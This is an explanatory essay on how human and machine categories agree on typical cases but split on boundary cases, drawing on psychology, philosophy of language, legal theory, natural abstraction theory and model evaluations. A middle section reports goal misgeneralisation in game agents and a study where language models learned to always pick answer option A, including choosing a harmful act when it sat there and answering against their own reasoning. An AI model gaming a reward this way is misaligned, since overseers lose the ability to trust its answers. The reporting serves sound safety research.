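# Human and machine categories: agreement on typical cases, disagreement on boundary cases

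## What does it mean to agree on typical cases but not on the boundary?

People sort things into categories such as *alive*, *person* and *vehicle*, and machines that learn from human language and records do too. Two people, or a person and a machine, can agree on every ordinary case and still disagree on an unusual one. Psychologists, philosophers of language and legal theorists have long studied this pattern among people. It matters for artificial intelligence because people express much of what they value in terms of these categories, and how a machine classifies an unusual case can have important consequences.

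Suppose a doctor and a machine each classify the same several thousand hospital patients as living or dead, and they agree on every one. The next patient's brain has permanently stopped working, but a ventilator keeps the heart beating. The doctor classifies this patient as dead, and the machine classifies the patient as alive. Whether surgeons may remove the organs depends on which classification the hospital follows, and the agreement on earlier patients doesn't settle which one it should follow.

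People also disagree about whether an uploaded mind would be a person. An uploaded mind would be a computer program that copies the workings of one human brain closely enough to go on thinking as that human did. It can also be unclear whether a genetically modified animal still belongs to its species if it keeps nearly all the species' traits but lacks one that people thought was essential.

### Categories, concepts and typical members

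A judge's *category* is the set of things that the judge, human or machine, counts as covered by a word. The judge's *concept* is whatever inside the judge determines what goes into that set. The doctor and the machine have almost the same category of living patients but perhaps very different concepts, one based on the brain and the other on the pulse. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter from a free psychology textbook, draws the distinction a little differently. It places the category of trucks in the world and the concept of trucks in someone's head, so the concept can be wrong. Defining a category by a judge's verdicts leaves open whether a hard case has a correct one.

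Western philosophy long treated category membership as all or nothing. On this view, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the classical view, a thing is a bird if it meets the necessary and sufficient conditions for being one, and no bird is more of a bird than another.

Experiments in the 1970s challenged that picture. *Family Resemblances*, by the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975), started from ratings of how well items fitted people's idea of a category. Among twenty vehicles, a car ranked first, a truck second, a bicycle seventh, an airplane eighth, skates eighteenth and an elevator last. Rosch and Mervis then had 400 students list the attributes of items from six categories, with a minute and a half for each item, and gave each item a higher score when more members of its category shared its attributes. Items rated as better fits tended to have higher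 scores. The students' lists contained no set of attributes common to all vehicles, or to all fruit or furniture. Two of the six categories had no attribute that applied to all twenty members. The other four had one each, and some of these were as unspecific as "you eat it" for fruit.

*Typicality* is how good an example of its category people rate a thing to be. A *typical member* is one that people accept readily and almost unanimously, as they accept a robin as a bird. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch collected evidence that typicality predicts a good deal of behaviour. People are quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category, children learn typical members first, and adults asked to list a category's members tend to start with typical ones. Typicality also affects ordinary speech. English speakers will say that a penguin is technically a bird, but it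 would be odd to say that of a robin. In a sentence about birds twittering on a telephone wire, "sparrow" can replace "bird", but "turkey" makes the sentence ludicrous.

The most useful finding in that chapter for comparing human and machine judges is that people agree overwhelmingly on how good an example of a category something is, even when they dispute the category's boundaries. Agreement on typical cases and disagreement on boundary cases therefore occur together among people, as well as between people and machines.

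A *boundary case* is a thing whose membership in a category is unclear or disputed because it has some of the category's usual features and lacks others. In *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978), students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but disagreed about bookends. Little depends on whether bookends count as furniture. A boundary case is *value-laden* when the verdict changes what someone may, must or must not do, as it does for the patient on the ventilator.

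People who want a machine to act on human values usually state those values in words, such as "do not kill a person" or "do not bury the living." *Value transfer* means getting a machine to act on human values through the categories people use to state them. If the machine's category of persons leaves out someone whom people would include, the machine can obey "do not kill a person" to the letter and still kill someone the rule was meant to protect.

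### Cases that nobody foresaw

Some boundary cases did not exist when people settled how to use a word. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called the resulting gap in the word's use *open texture*. He imagined finding a cat next door that later grew to a gigantic size, or that came back to life after dying, and asked whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any fact outside language determines whether the word applies.

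Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because their use fluctuates, and a sharper rule can fix that. For instance, speakers could agree to call a man tall if he stands at least 1.835 metres. Chemists use "gold" quite definitely, but if they found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation, they might have to amend the definition. According to a passage Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, speakers cannot foresee all the conditions in which they will use a term, so no definition written beforehand can rule out every such surprise.

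The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example, which Shapiro and Roberts take up, is harder to dismiss than giant cats because technology has already produced it. For most of history the woman who supplied the ovum also carried the child, so speakers could assume that "mother" referred to one woman (adoptive mothers and stepmothers aside). Now that one woman can supply the ovum, a second carry the foetus and a third rear the baby, Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which is the real mother. The ventilator created a similar problem for the word "dead". A community that meets such a case can decide whether the word applies, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Any of these responses can still leave later, unforeseen cases unsettled.

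Some philosophers doubt that open texture reaches as far as Waismann thought. On a view associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, a word like "gold" refers to a kind whose boundaries nature sets, and future scientists will find out whether a strange sample belongs to it. If "alive" worked like that, its boundary cases would already have answers for researchers to discover. Shapiro and Roberts neither endorse nor reject the metaphysics, but they observe that people classify for many purposes besides scientific ones. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a different criticism, that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate claims about meaning (a word has no settled application to a case) from claims about knowledge (speakers do not know what the application is).

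In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that people could not communicate with a general word unless it had a *core* of standard instances that nobody doubts. Around the core lies a *penumbra* of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances but lack others or have extra features of their own. Somebody has to decide these cases even though the language doesn't settle them. New ones keep arising because human invention and natural processes keep producing variants of familiar things.

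On Hart's account, deduction cannot decide a penumbral case. Nothing follows from "no vehicles" about roller skates until someone decides whether they count as vehicles for the purpose of the rule. Fact situations, Hart wrote, "do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded". Whoever decides takes responsibility for the practical consequences. Some idea of what the law ought to be makes one decision better than another, but Hart warned against concluding that this idea must be a moral one. A machine that checks visitors at the park gate makes the same sort of decision, whether or not people noticed that they had delegated it.

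Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, challenged the core with the example of citizens who want to put a fully working military truck in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park*, the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought it far from clear that the rule should exclude it, or even that it counts as a vehicle in the context of this rule, until one has asked what the rule is for. If Fuller was right, a machine could share the ordinary category of vehicles exactly and still misapply the rule to a standard truck. Matching categories would then be only part of value transfer, and the machine would also need some understanding of the purpose behind the words.

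### Three kinds of mismatch

A person and a machine can disagree about vehicles by ranking them differently by typicality, drawing the category's boundary in different places, or drawing the same boundary for different reasons. These disagreements are easy to confuse, but they differ greatly in how they can affect an action.

Ranking a category's members differently is the most harmless kind of disagreement. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, showed that people can rank members even when they think the category has a sharp boundary. They asked people to rate examples of fruit and vehicles, and also of supposedly well-defined categories such as odd numbers, and got graded ratings for all of them. In a later experiment, they first asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. The participants judged "odd number"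 to be well defined, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. Two people could therefore rank the odd numbers in opposite orders and agree on which numbers are odd.

A ranking is also a poor guide to action. The list that Rosch and Mervis used ranked wheelchairs twelfth among vehicles and tanks thirteenth, so a park keeper who excluded the twelve best examples would turn away wheelchairs and admit tanks.

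Judges can also rank items in the same order and still place the category boundary differently. The psychologist James Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, proposes that typicality and membership both depend on an item's similarity to the concept, but in different ways. Typicality keeps rising with similarity. Membership, measured by the proportion of people who say the item belongs, stays near zero for dissimilar items, rises through a borderline region and then levels off near one. Robins and penguins are both similar enough to the concept to count fully as birds, though robins are more typical. The model gave a good first approximation to judgments of 482 items in 17 categories. It leaves out some known complications, such as people's belief that a hidden essence can determine membership regardless of outward resemblance.

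Suppose two judges both give similarity scores of 0.9 to a car, 0.6 to a bicycle and 0.3 to roller skates. One counts anything above 0.5 as a vehicle, and the other counts anything above 0.7. They rank the three items identically but disagree about whether the bicycle is a vehicle. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that large language models reproduce human-like typicality ratings. This is real agreement, but it does not show where the models' category boundaries are.

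When an action depends on whether something belongs to a category, two judges who draw the boundary differently can act differently. If two park keepers disagree about whether a bicycle is a vehicle, one stops the cyclist and the other lets the cyclist through. The number of disputed items is a bad measure of the harm, because disagreeing about a hundred objects that nobody will ever bring to a park may do less harm than disagreeing about one kind of patient.

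Differences in ranking sometimes affect actions indirectly, by changing what a judge believes about a thing or where the judge draws the category's boundary. People who are told that robins have more potassium in their blood than humans do are more likely to conclude that all birds do than people who are told the same about penguins, so a judge with a different ranking may generalise differently from the same fact. Typicality can also affect judgments of membership. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes research in which people were much more likely to deny that a triangle with three unequal sides is a "real" triangle than to deny that an equilateral one is.

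Two people can agree on every familiar case for different reasons and then disagree on a new one. Suppose one park keeper turns vehicles away because they are noisy and another because they might run over a child. Cars, trucks and motorcycles are both noisy and dangerous, and prams are neither, so the two keepers agree for years. Then a nearly silent electric car arrives, and only the keeper who worries about children stops it. Their reasons had always differed, but this was the first time the difference affected their decisions. In the same way, the doctor and the machine had different reasons but gave the same answers until the patient on the ventilator arrived.

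Typicality ratings would not reliably have revealed the difference beforehand. Rosch warned that the facts about typicality limit which theories of how a mind represents a category could be true, but don't settle which one is. If two judges would agree on every possible case, their different reasons might matter only when someone asked them to explain their judgments. Waismann's argument gives reason to doubt that anyone could check in advance whether two judges would always agree.

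### The question and four answers to it

Value transfer therefore depends on how a machine classifies value-laden boundary cases, including cases nobody has met yet. Views differ on how much a machine's categories must agree with human ones before it can act on human values. One view is that the agreement must be close to exact. Another is that minds studying the same world converge on much the same categories anyway. A third is that overlap on the cases that matter is enough, even if the categories differ elsewhere. A fourth is that people have to settle the boundary by a procedure they endorse.

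## Why can two learners match on ordinary cases and split on unusual ones?

The two park keepers agreed for years because noise and danger occurred together in every vehicle they met. A learner (any person or machine that forms a concept from examples) faces the same situation when learning the word "alive" from ordinary cases. Ordinary living patients have a heartbeat, a working brain and a memory of yesterday, and ordinary corpses have none of these, so many different rules sort them all correctly. If the list of features is short, one can count these rules. They can give different answers for a boundary case, which has some of the features but not others.

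### Four features and 16,384 categories

Suppose a learner describes things by four yes/no features of a living person: a heartbeat, brain function, a biological body and continuous memory. These features have 2^4 = 16 possible combinations. A category of living persons either includes or excludes each combination, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible categories.

The learner's examples include only healthy people, who have all four features and count as living persons, and stones, which have none of the features and don't count as living persons. These examples show how to classify two of the 16 possible feature profiles but leave the other 14 undecided, so 2^14 = 16,384 categories still fit. Another million healthy people and stones would not rule out any of these categories, because they would only repeat the same two profiles.

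The examples also provide no evidence about how to classify any particular unseen profile. The patient on the ventilator has a heartbeat and a biological body, but no brain function and no continuing memory. Exactly half of the 16,384 categories that fit the examples include this patient. If two learners each picked one of these categories at random, they would agree about every healthy person and every stone, but disagree about this patient half the time.

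### What a preference for simple rules can do

Real learners favour some categories over others. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) uses the term simplicity bias for the hypothesis that the usual method of training neural networks steers them towards structurally simple representations that generalise well. If two learners share such a preference, they choose from far fewer categories. One way to measure simplicity is to count how many of the four features a rule uses.

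| Features a rule may consult | Categories that fit the examples | Of these, how many include the ventilator patient | Of these, how many include a patient with total amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Up to two | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Up to three | 236 | 118 | 145 |
| Up to four | 16,384 | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Only four one-feature rules fit: "has a heartbeat", "has brain function", "has a biological body" and "has continuous memory". Each of the six pairs of features adds two more rules, "has both" and "has either", for a total of 16.

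Reducing 16,384 categories to four doesn't make learners any more likely to agree about the ventilator patient. The heartbeat and body rules include the patient, and the brain and memory rules do not. In every row, equal numbers of rules include and exclude the patient, because the patient has exactly two of the four features. A patient with total amnesia lacks only memory, so two learners choosing at random among the one-feature rules would disagree about this patient 37.5% of the time, down from 50% without a preference for simple rules. That preference therefore mostly increases agreement on cases that were already close to typical.

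The learners would choose the same rule out of the four only if they agreed on which feature is simplest, and that depends on what each can easily detect. A hospital machine may receive the pulse as a single number, whereas a visiting relative first notices whether the patient answers. Even if both learners chose the same rule, it might not be the one people use. Someone who thinks a living person needs both brain function and a biological body is using two features, and a learner that stops at one will never find that rule.

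Examples that separate the features help a learner far more than ordinary ones. One ventilator patient whom the teacher calls dead rules out both the heartbeat rule and the body rule, and one living patient with amnesia rules out the memory rule. After those two examples, a learner that considers only one-feature rules is left with only the brain-function rule, while a learner with no preference for simplicity would still have 4,096 categories to choose from.

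### Trained systems that followed the wrong feature

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to earn more reward, to train agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

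The score alone could easily have looked like partial success and hidden the problem. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Most of the time, the trained agent picked up the coin because the coin happened to be in its path.

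As in the four-feature case, a few examples that separated the two features made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins placed anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze game where a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

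The reward in these games was correct, but the *training distribution*, meaning the range and frequency of cases from which a machine learned, caused the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce a system that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. A machine trained on an evaluator's verdicts may therefore learn to predict the evaluator instead of to be honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training.

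The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the 2021 coin experiment to explain the idea. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports the same failure in language models. The researchers turned maths problems into four-option questions and always put the correct answer at option A during training. Only correct answers were rewarded, but always choosing A earned as much reward as solving the problems. They then shuffled the options on 135 new questions. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the share of its answers that were A rose from 26% to 94%. Some larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family went through the same training and kept solving the problems, but size alone did not predict which models would fail.

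Many of the models that failed could still do the maths. A second language model, acting as judge, found that one Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters chose the wrong option on about 66% of the questions even though its written reasoning supported the correct answer. This matters for value transfer because a machine can represent the intended concept well and still act on a different feature. In another test, Mishra and colleagues gave the most susceptible model a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It picked the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A, and in none when it was option B. This test used a single prompt, and every model in the study is small by current standards, so the result is better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it happens in leading models.

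It also seems hard to predict from general principles which feature a machine will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, tested them on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape tended to matter more than colour (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Both teams trained neural networks on images with the same algorithm, but they used different objects.

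Brown and Young also trained some agents on one goal and then on another, and found that features of the first goal kept influencing the agents' choices afterwards. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping their order could significantly change the final preferences. So two learners that see the same examples in different orders can still split.

### Model splintering

In the four-feature example, the learner's list of features stays fixed, but a new case often changes the features too. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher (not the Armstrong of the odd-number experiments), has studied how this affects concepts and goals.

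Armstrong starts by observing that most words for kinds of things pick out a bundle of features that usually go together. His early essay *Web of connotations* revisits an argument about whether a thermostat has beliefs. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that it did, in a minimal sense. The philosopher John Searle replied by listing the rich and varied properties of human beliefs. Armstrong remarks that one could call Searle's kind "human-like beliefs" and McCarthy's "simplified beliefs". A concept's web of connotations is the set of properties that normally accompany it. A thermostat has only one or two of the properties in the web for "belief", so someone who hears that it has beliefs can easily assume that it has the others too.

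Armstrong separates three things that are easy to run together:

- *Model splintering* happens when features or concepts that worked in one world-model break down in the move to another.
- *Value splintering* happens when a goal, preference or reward stops giving clear verdicts because the concepts in it have splintered.
- *Concept extrapolation* is the work of extending an old concept into the new world-model. It is a response to splintering, and it can go well or badly.

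A world-model here is a set of features and the probabilities that connect them. Armstrong illustrates splintering with a factory that sorts "rubes", which are smooth red cubes, from "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs. Suppose the old model contains only colour, and the goal is to count the red objects. A richer model adds shape and texture, so the goal could now mean counting the red objects, the cubes or the smooth objects. As long as every object is an ordinary rube or blegg, these counts are the same and nothing has splintered. If a single furry red cube appears among a billion ordinary rubes, the count of smooth objects is one lower than the other two.

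The same change happens in the hospital. Dividing patients into the living and the dead takes only one feature. Intensive care requires a finer model that separates circulation from brain function, and "alive" splinters. The rule "do not bury the living" splinters too, because it no longer settles what to do with the patient on the ventilator. A concept can also splinter without affecting a value, as "furniture" does over bookends. An uploaded mind would splinter one of the four features itself, because "brain function" could mean either the activity of living tissue or the processing that the tissue carries out. Nobody can fill in the upload's profile without choosing between these meanings.

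A learner can meet an unfamiliar case without changing its world-model. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, for example, may misclassify its first white cat even though the features it uses haven't changed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong places unfamiliar cases and changes of world-model on one continuum. At one end is a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car. At the other end are changes so deep that it is unclear how to carry the old concept over.

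Some old concepts have one clear successor and others have several. Armstrong thinks relativity left little choice about how to rework inertial mass. The everyday concepts of hot and cold have at least two successors, the physicist's temperature and the neuroscientist's account of how warmth feels. Moral concepts can carry over too. His favourite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which its writers did not intend. He does not think any theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and he regards the question as largely experimental.

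The interview also suggests that four features is far too few. Armstrong describes a task in which each image shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. A machine could use any of hundreds, since each curve of each zero is enough to tell the images apart. Even ten yes/no features give 1,024 profiles, and examples of "all present" and "all absent" leave 2^1022 possible categories, a number with more than 300 digits. Which possible splits matter depends on which features stop occurring together in later data.

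### The natural abstraction hypothesis

This counting argument treats features as independent, but in the world they depend on one another. The heart supplies the brain with blood, and the brain drives the breathing that keeps the heart going. A learner that understood such connections would never consider most of the 16,384 categories. People who expect minds to converge base their argument on this kind of structure.

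John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that very different minds studying the same world arrive at largely the same concepts. AISafety.info, an introductory site, illustrates the reasoning with a wheel. An exact description of the wheel's atoms would take more than 10^26 numbers, but its effects on distant things depend almost entirely on a few of them, such as its shape and how it turns. Any mind that has to predict or use wheels benefits from keeping those few numbers and dropping the rest. The hypothesis also includes the claim that people's ordinary concepts are roughly the efficient ones. If so, aliens and superintelligent machines would have them too.

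A fair amount of evidence supports the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. A word has so many possible meanings that babies could do this only if they had narrowed down the candidates before hearing it. Researchers also find human-interpretable structure inside neural networks, and can often graft parts of one network onto another. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* lists two reasons, besides simplicity bias, why networks might converge. Larger networks can express more behaviours, so their ranges are more likely to overlap, and fewer representations can serve many tasks at once than can serve a single task. How far the convergence goes is still unclear.

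If the hypothesis holds, value transfer becomes much easier, because a machine would already have most of the concepts people use to state their values. According to AISafety.info, some parts of human values, and many of the things people care about, are plausibly natural abstractions, but any specific moral outlook is unlikely to be one. The site also says that nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, and that the theory still lacks a good technical definition.

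### What the natural latents theorem guarantees

Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to supply some of the missing mathematics. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a *latent*, a variable not observed directly. The unknown bias of a die, for example, is a latent that explains why one batch of rolls resembles another. Alice and Bob may use quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that hers is translatable, meaning that Bob's fully determines it.

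Their answer is that her latent, Λ, must meet two conditions.

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ have nothing further to say about each other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

A latent that satisfies both is a *natural latent*. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, measuring either of two well-separated chunks gives the temperature. Once the temperature is known, knowing the detailed motions in one chunk doesn't help predict the motions in the other.

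The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" half holds because Bob's latent must contain everything X₁ and X₂ share, and a natural latent is part of what they share, since it can be recovered from either one. For the "only if" half, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other.

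If the conditions are off by a small number of bits, Bob's latent still leaves only a little uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell had thought they could extend the result to a looser sort of latent, where each part need only be as informative as both together. But according to an update to the *Natural Latents* post, which presents the same work, their proof had a fatal flaw and the problem is open.

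### Does the guarantee reach boundary cases?

To apply the two conditions to the hospital example, let X₁ be heartbeat and X₂ be brain function. Among ordinary patients, "alive" satisfies redundancy because either feature is enough to determine it. The ventilator patient has a heartbeat, like living patients, but no brain function, like dead ones. The two features can give the same value of the latent for this patient only if the latent has the same value for the living and the dead. Such a latent carries no information, so it cannot explain why heartbeat and brain function usually go together. If the ventilator patient is possible at all, these two features have no exact natural latent.

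An approximate guarantee still holds, but it does not ensure agreement on boundary cases. Suppose that among 10,000 patients, 5,000 have both a heartbeat and brain function, 4,999 have neither, and one, on a ventilator, has only a heartbeat. Alice's latent is heartbeat and Bob's is brain function. Both satisfy mediation exactly and redundancy to within about 0.0014 bits, where a fair coin toss is one bit. The theorem therefore applies, and either latent almost perfectly determines the other. Alice and Bob still disagree about the patient on the ventilator. The theorem allows this because the error is an average over all patients, and one patient in 10,000 adds very little to it.

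The approximation gets worse as the unusual case becomes more common. If the three kinds of patient were equally common, the error would be about 0.67 bits. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* proves a related theorem: if a latent stays approximately natural however the mix of several populations changes, then it is approximately natural within each population, including the rare ones. A concept that met this condition would deserve more trust in boundary cases, but neither heartbeat nor brain function meets it as a summary of the two features.

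A defender of natural abstractions can reasonably reply that heartbeat and brain function are the wrong pair to summarise. Circulation shows up in the pulse, blood pressure and skin colour, while brain function shows up in reflexes, electrical activity and responses to speech. Each could be close to a natural latent over its own signs, even in the patient on the ventilator. Two learners who had both concepts would describe that patient in the same way.

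The learners could still disagree about which of the two "alive" refers to. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their reasoners would have to work out which words go with which latents, and AISafety.info acknowledges that one human concept may correspond to several natural ones. On this view, the learners have two serious candidates instead of 16,384. People would still have to choose between them, but they could state their choice in terms the machine already has.

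## How closely do current models match human categories?

Researchers have mostly looked for mismatches between human and machine categories in areas like birds, furniture and fruit, where a wrong answer costs little.

### Sorting 1,049 everyday items

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised human ratings from classic psychology experiments, collected in the 1970s by Rosch and, separately, by McCloskey and Glucksberg. This gave them human data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, which they compared with more than 40 openly available language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

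Shani and colleagues compared human categories with the way models represent words, rather than asking a model questions such as whether a robin is a bird. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers called an *embedding*, and words with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The researchers used a standard algorithm, k-means, to group similar embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then measured how well the clusters matched the categories.

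Their main measure was *adjusted mutual information* (AMI). Mutual information (MI) is the amount by which knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its human category. The adjustment removes the overlap that random grouping would produce. In its common form,

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (average entropy of the two groupings − expected MI),

where a grouping's entropy is the uncertainty about which group an item is in. The score is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for identical groupings. It is not a percentage of correct answers. If a model sorts four birds and four fruits into two clusters and puts one bird in with the fruit, it has placed seven of the eight items correctly, but its AMI is 0.50.

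Every model did better than chance. The average AMI was about 0.45 for input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's internal layer that best matched people. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, equalling or beating models a hundred times larger.

Shani and colleagues measured how close the embedding of each item, such as "robin", was to the embedding of its category's name, such as "bird". They compared this ranking with people's typicality ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. Most models scored below 0.2, and BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best matched people's typicality ratings less closely than the input embeddings did.

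Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure. Their evidence doesn't fully support the claim about boundaries. In the example with four birds and four fruits, the AMI is 0.50 whether the misplaced bird is a robin or a penguin, so the score doesn't show which items a model gets wrong. Clustering also assigns every item to a group, so it can't show that a model would leave an item out. The human data list "bat" as an atypical bird, so a model that grouped bats with other mammals would presumably score lower.

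### Asking models for their judgments

How closely models match human typicality ratings depends on the method. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work by Heyman and Heyman, who found in 2019 that simple word embeddings predicted typicality ratings poorly. When they asked ChatGPT for ratings in 2024, its answers were comparable to people's (0.60 to 0.64). Shani and colleagues had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their developers don't release the embeddings. The low correlations they found are therefore weak evidence of how a leading model would answer if asked how typical a penguin is.

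*The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on the same 93 words in two tasks, and their scores depended heavily on the form of the question. When the researchers named a dimension of meaning and asked how strongly a word related to it, the models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling, an estimate of the best score that the variation among people allows. When the models had to list a word's properties unprompted, they reached only 31.8%. The second task is closer to classifying an unusual case, where a machine has to identify the feature that matters without being told.

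Larger models' ratings seem to be closer to people's. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five models with 20 people on 766 words and found that the larger models' ratings had a more human-like structure, though not equally on every dimension. Model size accounted for only about 16% of the variation in similarity.

Asking for verdicts doesn't always produce good agreement. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, asked people and models how likely everyday events are. One question was how likely someone who thanks their boss is to mean it, and another was how likely that person is to be in tears. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

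κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two judges agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. Of 28 combinations of model and method, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning on exceeded 0.4 for both typical events (0.43) and atypical events (0.51). κ can be low even when judges mostly agree if nearly all the answers fall in one category, which may partly explain the result for typical events. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the other models answered the same questions and did worse.

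### Coarse and fine meanings

Choosing what a word means in a sentence is also a kind of categorisation. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) compared recent leading models with experts on this task. The models had to pick the right meaning of a word in context from WordNet, a dictionary database that divides words into very fine senses. On 4,861 items, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%.

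The hardest items give more informative results. A panel of models flagged items whose existing answer looked doubtful, and three professional lexicographers independently judged 363 of them. For 307 of these, the lexicographers' choices supported an answer that the researchers could score against. The researchers also rescored everything with a list of meanings that merged closely related senses.

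| Measure on the hard items | Fine senses | Coarse senses |
|---|---|---|
| All three experts chose the same sense (363 items) | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.5's accuracy (307 items) | 66.1% | 87.0% |
| Agreement between experts (κ, 307 items) | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| Agreement between experts and models (κ, 307 items) | 0.551 | 0.812 |

With coarse senses, a model agreed with an expert about as well as the experts agreed with one another. With fine senses, agreement between a model and an expert was 0.049 lower than agreement between experts (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.092). Merging senses is bound to raise agreement somewhat, so Philippov and colleagues also merged them at random, keeping the groups the same size. Random merging raised the models' accuracy on the hard items by 9 to 10 points on average, while the real coarse senses raised it by 19 to 22 points. The models and the experts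 therefore had trouble with many of the same distinctions.

In one disputed item, a news story about a court ruling said there was no evidence the jury had acted out of passion. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence", grounds for belief, and the third chose the legal sense. The coarse list, which Philippov and colleagues built for a learners' dictionary, merges the two. The merger does no harm there, but a court deciding what a jury may hear needs the distinction. Agreement on coarse meanings is therefore reassuring only for decisions that don't depend on the finer ones.

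### Models agree with one another more than with people

On the same hard items, models agreed with one another (coarse κ = 0.932) far more than any person agreed with anyone else. Philippov and colleagues attribute this to shared biases and don't treat it as evidence that the models are right. In one sentence about a "negotiation text", all three experts took "negotiation" to mean the activity of negotiating, but all three models chose a different fine sense, a discussion intended to produce an agreement.

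*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found the same uniformity with a simpler test. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," and ran each prompt eight times. The models answered "oak" to the tree prompt 95% of the time. In an older survey, 31% of people named oak first. Across the 20 categories in both the census and the survey, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but models named it in 3 of 828 answers.

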